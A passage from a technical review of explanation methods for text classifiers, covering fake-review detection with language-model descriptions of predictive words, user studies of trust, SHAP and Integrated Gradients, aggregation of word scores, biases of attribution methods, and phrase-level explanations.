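All four language models became more accurate with the descriptions. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the published precision and recall. As before, a higher d′ means a judge is better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones.

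| Model | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% → 67.8% | 36.1% → 44.9% | 5.9% → 9.4% | 1.21 → 1.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% → 69.6% | 48.4% → 58.4% | 14.6% → 19.1% | 1.01 → 1.08 |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% → 59.6% | 19.4% → 28.1% | 9.1% → 8.9% | 0.47 → 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% → 66.0% | 36.3% → 42.4% | 8.5% → 10.4% | 1.02 → 1.07 |

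Qu and colleagues conclude that the descriptions capture real patterns, but only Nova Pro, the weakest of the four models, clearly got better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. The other three hardly improved at this. They called very few reviews fake without the descriptions and more with them, which raises accuracy when half the reviews are fake. A prompt that only mentioned that half were fake might have had much the same effect.

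The test is also somewhat circular, because the words came from the same 1,600 reviews that the models then classified. The models received the descriptions as a set, so a few good ones could make up for several useless ones. An ablation test that leaves out one description at a time would show which ones help.

Another comparison better supports starting from the words. Qu and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 write two more sets of descriptions, one from its general knowledge and one after reading 30 genuine and 30 fake reviews.

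| Source of the descriptions | Accuracy of Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| No descriptions | 66.9% |
| General knowledge | 59.9% |
| A sample of 60 reviews | 62.7% |
| The 30 predictive words | 69.6% |

Both alternatives made Haiku less accurate than it had been with no descriptions. The validation step can therefore catch bad descriptions, and explanations of fakes that sound right to a language model can reduce accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the classifier's words, since they summarise all 1,600 reviews while the sample contained only 60. Still, a developer who skipped the classifier and asked a language model how to spot fakes would have received advice that made Haiku less accurate than no advice.

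### Do the descriptions hold in other cities?

To avoid testing only on Chicago, Qu and colleagues trained logistic regression on the Chicago reviews and tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in the three other cities. For this they had to turn each description into a number for each review. They used Gemma-7b, a language model that anyone can download, and prompted it to write a hotel review with the habit *p*. They then calculated the probability that it would produce the actual review *r*, word by word:

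$$P(r \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid p, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the words of the review. If a review fits a habit well, its words should be more probable after a prompt that describes the habit.

| What the classifier used | Fakes caught (of 240) | Genuine reviews called fake (of 240) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 143 | 28 | 74.0% |
| Scores for the nine habits | 206 | 102 | 71.7% |
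| Both | 160 | 26 | 77.9% |

Qu and colleagues report that the habits had a higher F1 score for fakes than the words did (0.75 versus 0.70), but slightly lower accuracy, because they wrongly flagged 102 genuine reviews as fake. The combination is more convincing, because it caught 17 more fakes than the words alone, with two fewer false alarms.

It is less clear whether the habits themselves caused the improvement. The formula multiplies one probability per word, so long reviews get far lower scores than short ones. If every word had a probability of 10%, a 50-word review would score 10⁻⁵⁰ and a 100-word review 10⁻¹⁰⁰, whatever the habit. The scores also reflect how predictable the writing is in general, and invented reviews may well be more predictable. A good control would calculate the same scores with prompts about irrelevant habits, such as writing about the weather. If those improved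 the classifier just as much, length or predictability would be the more likely explanation.

### What people do with the descriptions

The most relevant evidence about people comes from *Understanding the Effects of Explaining Predictive but Unintuitive Features in Human-XAI Interaction* (2025), Qu, Arguello and Wang's follow-up to their sentiment study. By their summary, 220 people tried to detect fake reviews, and those who had been given the conjectured habits did significantly better without an algorithm's help than those who had seen only the predictive words.

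This result is important because people who judge reviews without an algorithm can't score well by copying its labels, so they must have learned something from the descriptions. Bare words are a weak baseline, however, since the interviews by Lai and colleagues had already shown that people could do little with them. It would be useful to know whether descriptions from a language model also work better than guidelines written by a researcher. The two share many cues, including family stories in fakes and concrete details in genuine reviews.

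Qu and colleagues also observed eight people in a laboratory. Each saw the classifier's label while judging four genuine and four fake reviews, with and without a description beside each highlighted word. The highlighted words alone confused all eight, who guessed at reasons, often inconsistently. With the descriptions, all eight began to think about broader patterns of writing. Seven accepted some descriptions and rejected others, usually depending on whether the descriptions matched their own ideas about fake reviews.

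Qu and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. This interpretation would be reasonable for sentiment, where people's own ideas are mostly right. But people who rely on their own ideas about fake reviews score about 51%, so agreement with those ideas is weak evidence that a description is correct. A participant who rejects a surprising description may miss something they could have learned from the classifier. To show that trust was calibrated, the researchers would have to find that participants accepted true descriptions more often than false ones.

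### When a fluent explanation only sounds informative

People who read a language model's explanation of its prediction may feel that they understand more than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

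*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examined a related use, in which a language model turns importance scores into prose. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained its forecasts in a few sentences. In earlier work, such explanations had scored above 4 out of 5 for quality. The same two language models were the judges in the new experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

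Across five experiments and 2,730 judgements, the explanations never significantly improved accuracy. In one experiment, the judges estimated how far off a forecast was. Some read the right explanation, some read one written for a different week, and some read none.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
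| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The irrelevant text raised confidence almost as much as the real explanation did, much as random shading made Lai and Tan's participants follow the classifier more often. The effect was only about a tenth of a point, and in another of the experiments, adding an explanation to the same data did not significantly raise confidence.

The most worrying result came when Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data behind some forecasts, replacing recent consumption figures with ones that were too low for winter or too high for summer. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and only 15% with one. With explanations, they also wrongly rejected fewer of the sound forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5.0%. Their ability to tell sound forecasts from corrupted ones was about the same in both cases (d′ of about 1.1), so the explanations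 seem to have made them readier to call any forecast reliable, which is dangerous only when the data are corrupted.

These explanations mostly restated importance scores that the judges could already see. A description of a habit adds information that the word "Chicago" doesn't give, which may be why the descriptions helped people detect fakes. Because of that added information, a description can also be wrong in ways that a faithful restatement can't, so the validation step matters more.

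Lukassen and colleagues suggest some remedies, which they have not yet tested. A language model could generate an argument against a prediction or for the opposite answer. For "Chicago", the argument might be that the fakes came from crowdworkers and the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and that the difference might have nothing to do with lying. They also suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation. If a classifier was trained on Chicago hotels, for example, the warning could be that the current review is about a hotel in New York.

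## Do the same displays work for neural classifiers?

No study appears to have tested the pie chart, example reviews or phrases on counterintuitive words in a neural classifier. Qu and colleagues trained only logistic regression classifiers and left other kinds to future work. The displays would probably need changes, because a neural classifier has no single coefficient for "problems" that they could explain.

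### One word, many scores

In logistic regression, "problems" always pushes the prediction in the same direction. A neural classifier processes the word with its neighbours, so it can contribute to a positive prediction in "no problems" and a negative one in "many problems". Explanation methods therefore score the word separately in each text.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, hides all the words of a text and then reveals them one at a time, recording how much each word changes the output. The change depends on which words are already visible, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Suppose that a neural classifier produces these log-odds of a positive review:

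| Visible words | "no problems" | "many problems" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only "no" or "many" | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Only "problems" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Both | +2.0 | −2.1 |

In "no problems", revealing "problems" before "no" lowers the log-odds by 1.5, but revealing it after "no" raises them by 2.2, for an average change of +0.35. The same calculation gives −1.85 for "problems" in "many problems".

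For a text with a set of words *F*, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where *S* is the set of words already visible and *f* is the classifier's output. A text of 20 words has about a million such sets, so software usually tests a sample of them and estimates the scores with a weighted regression. For the log-odds in logistic regression, the order makes no difference. If words occur independently, a word's score is just its coefficient times the gap between its value in the review and its average value.

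Integrated Gradients, as mentioned earlier, moves step by step from a blank text *x′* to the real text *x*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend a blank text in which the numbers that represent each word are all zero, and found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. At each step, the method measures how sensitive the output *F* is to each number, then averages these sensitivities and multiplies by the distance travelled:

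$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Adding up the results for all the numbers that represent a word gives the word's score.

With both methods, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the starting point, but the methods can divide that difference differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, starting from zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while averaging over orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer somewhat subjective. Mathematicians have found several sets of rules that only Integrated Gradients satisfies, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each uniqueness proof fixes the type of method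 and the path in advance.

### Finding counterintuitive words by averaging

To find counterintuitive words, a developer could average each word's scores over many texts and compare the sign of the average with the sentiment people expect. In the earlier figures, 51 of the 100 reviews with "problems" negate it and 49 don't. If the negated uses all scored +0.35 and the others −1.85, the average would be −0.73. People expect "problems" to be negative, so this search would miss it. A word that is counterintuitive in logistic regression may therefore not stand out in a neural classifier trained on the same reviews. But the average doesn't describe either use of the word well.

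Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, describe another difficulty. They worked with Anchor, a method that marks a word as important if the classifier would usually keep its prediction as long as that word stayed, even if other words changed. Some of these markings are wrong. Adding them up favours common words, which collect many wrong markings, while dividing by the number of uses favours rare words. Their solution compares a word's share of all the marked uses with its share of all the unmarked ones:

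$$q = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{word's marked uses}}{\text{all marked uses}} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\cdot\frac{\text{word's unmarked uses}}{\text{all unmarked uses}}$$

Here α is the assumed probability that a marking is right. The following invented example has 1,000 marked uses and 99,000 unmarked ones in total, and α is 0.5:

| Word | Marked uses | Unmarked uses | Share of uses marked | *q* |
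|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 4,950 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Christmas | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0.080 |
| zither | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.002 |

"The" has the highest count and "zither" the highest share, but "Christmas" has the highest *q*. Mor and colleagues did find that "Christmas" was one of the strongest signs of spam in a BERT classifier for Amazon reviews of toys and games, and users might well want an explanation for that. The calculation was also slow in the original Anchor software, which took almost two days to process 10,000 texts, but improvements cut this to minutes.

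Averaging within groups of similar texts can keep more of the context. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) grouped scores by what the speaker was doing in each turn of a dialogue. When the researchers removed top words from individual texts, the classifier's output changed more if the words came from the grouped averages than if they came from one overall average. For the word "problems", a developer could calculate one average for uses after a negation and another for the rest.

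### Strange words that come from the explanation method

A coefficient in logistic regression is part of the classifier, but a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score comes from a further calculation, which can have its own biases. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases using random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with randomly assigned labels, so that the neural classifiers had nothing to learn. They trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, ten times each on 8,000 sequences, then used six methods to find the most important item in each of 1,000 test sequences.

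Since the labels were random, each of the 20 positions should have ranked first about 5% of the time. The table shows how far some of the methods departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the maximum). The position figures are for sequences of full stops and commas, and the symbol figures for sequences of many different punctuation marks.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Symbol, BERT | Symbol, ModernBERT |
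|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| A version of SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The simple gradient, which measures sensitivity only at the real text, had by far the strongest biases. ModernBERT wasn't clearly better than BERT. Its position bias was weaker in 13 of 18 comparisons, but its bias toward particular words or symbols was stronger in 15 of 18.

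The methods disagreed about the same classifiers, so at least some of them must have added a bias of their own, though some of these preferences could also come from the classifiers. The test was also extreme, because a classifier that has learned nothing has no important words to find. Kamp and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with classifiers that detected statements about causes almost perfectly (F1 above 0.98). They joined three sentences in all six possible orders and checked which sentence contained the top word. The preferences were mostly small, though with BERT the top word was slightly more often in the last sentence.

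In this experiment, LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence" as the top words for BERT. Integrated Gradients, applied to ModernBERT, picked some causal verbs but also punctuation and topic words such as "climate". ModernBERT may have learned that texts about the climate often discuss causes, or Integrated Gradients may have picked the wrong word. If the method is at fault, a display of training texts containing "climate" would explain something the classifier doesn't do, and users could easily find it convincing.

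Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar case in a network that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. Integrated Gradients marked "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish". A developer could replace "charles" with other names. If the prediction hardly changes, the score is probably misleading. Comparing several methods also helps, since Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others on position was also the most biased in all six cases they examined. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, because they may share a bias.

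### What the three displays would show

The pie chart would be the same for any classifier trained on the same reviews. For "problems", it would show 60% positive, even though the word's average score in the neural classifier above is −0.73. A more useful display would separate negated uses from other uses and show each group's average score beside its label shares: 94% of negated uses are in positive reviews, with an average score of +0.35, compared with 24% and −1.85 for other uses.

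The phrases would also describe the training data without showing that the classifier uses them, as they already do with logistic regression. A fairly simple remedy is available with a neural classifier, because the mining program could use the classifier itself, instead of BART, to rate how positive each phrase is. If the classifier rated "no more problems" as negative, users would learn that it handles negation badly. This test would not work on the classifiers in the 2024 study, which received "no more problems" as "problems". The ratings would also need some checking on full reviews, because a classifier trained on whole reviews may behave oddly on three-word phrases.

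Example reviews could stay random, or the program could choose the ones with the greatest estimated influence on a prediction. Qu and colleagues cite an estimation method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang and another by Garima Pruthi and colleagues. The second method saves copies of the network during training and checks whether a training review *z* and the review being explained, *z′*, would change its weights in similar directions:

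$$\text{influence}(z, z') \approx \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(w_t, z)\cdot\nabla \ell(w_t, z')$$

Here *w*ₜ stands for the weights in copy *t*, η is the training step size, and ℓ measures the network's error. The result is positive if training on *z* reduced the error on *z′*.

BERT has 110 million weights, so storing the changes to them for one review takes about 440 megabytes, and 200,000 reviews would take 88 terabytes for each copy of the network. Developers can save space by using only some of the weights, but this makes the estimates less accurate. The estimates are also hard to check, because training the same network twice from different random starting points can change a prediction more than removing one review does. A random sample of reviews that contain the puzzling word seems a better choice, since the most influential reviews may not contain it.

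### When the training data are unavailable

Many companies now classify reviews by prompting a large language model. They usually can't get its full training data, so they can show only a sample of reviews they have labelled themselves. A pie chart of these labels would show how customers use "problems", but not why the model treats the word as it does. A chart of the model's predictions on the same sample would at least describe its behaviour.

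Substitute texts can work reasonably well if they resemble the training data. *IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for a neural model that predicts who wrote a text. Users can see which other authors the model places nearby and which features of style those authors share. The substitute texts, written by these other authors, came from Reddit, and the model's training data included similar Reddit texts. Alshomary and colleagues warn that the explanations could be misleading if the substitutes came from a different kind of source.

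Three graduate students tested the new interface. Each judged whether the model was right in five cases with the interface and five with fixed explanations. All three much preferred the interface, but together they judged 13 of 15 cases correctly with either one. The study was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

### Explaining phrases instead of words

If the classifier treats "no problems" as a unit, scoring each word separately may confuse users unnecessarily. In the SHAP example, "problems" gets +0.35 and "no" gets +1.65. A single score of +2.0 for the phrase would make immediate sense.

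*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose these units themselves by dividing a prompt into words, phrases or sentences. The tool repeatedly removes some of the units, asks the language model for ten answers each time, and then estimates a SHAP score for each unit. In one example, a model had to decide whether to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to someone who dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences gave only a rough idea of the model's reasons. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the explanation's fidelity, which measures how well it matches changes in the model's answers, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

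In the first stage of a user study, ten people used the tool to create explanations for five kinds of task. The six with machine learning experience rated its ease of use 5.0 out of 7, and the four without rated it 3.0. Both groups found the tool helpful for understanding the model (5.8 and 6.3). In the second stage, four experts compared these explanations with ones from two automatic methods. They preferred the human-made explanations 64% of the time and those from the automatic methods 28% and 8% of the time.

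The result is encouraging, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. They also asked which explanation was most helpful, not whether it helped the experts predict the model's answers or find its mistakes. People may prefer units that match their own idea of the right reasons, even when the model used others. The fidelity score partly guards against this.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases, without human participants. They explained BERT and BART classifiers on two tasks that involve comparing two texts, one of them fact checking. They calculated importance in three ways for each model and task, which gave 12 comparisons.

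| Test | Best type of explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing the important words changes the prediction | Single words in 7 of 12, word pairs in 5 |
| Keeping only the important words preserves the prediction | Phrase pairs in 7 of 12, single words in 3 |
| Another neural network can use the explanation to predict the classifier's output | Phrase pairs in 9 of 12 |

Phrase pairs improved the second network's F1 score by up to 7.9 points and matched human annotations better than single words did. But they never scored best on the removal test, probably because longer phrases include words that don't affect the prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) cautions that removing words can produce texts unlike those the classifier trained on, so a changed prediction doesn't always mean the removed words were important.

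Sun and colleagues treat the second network as a stand-in for a human reader, citing earlier work in which the two agreed. This assumption is less safe for counterintuitive words, because a network can learn to associate "problems" with positive reviews even though a human reader would find that odd. A designer could still reasonably show a phrase first and let users open the scores for its individual words, since the phrase is easier to understand but the individual words sometimes show the cause more precisely.
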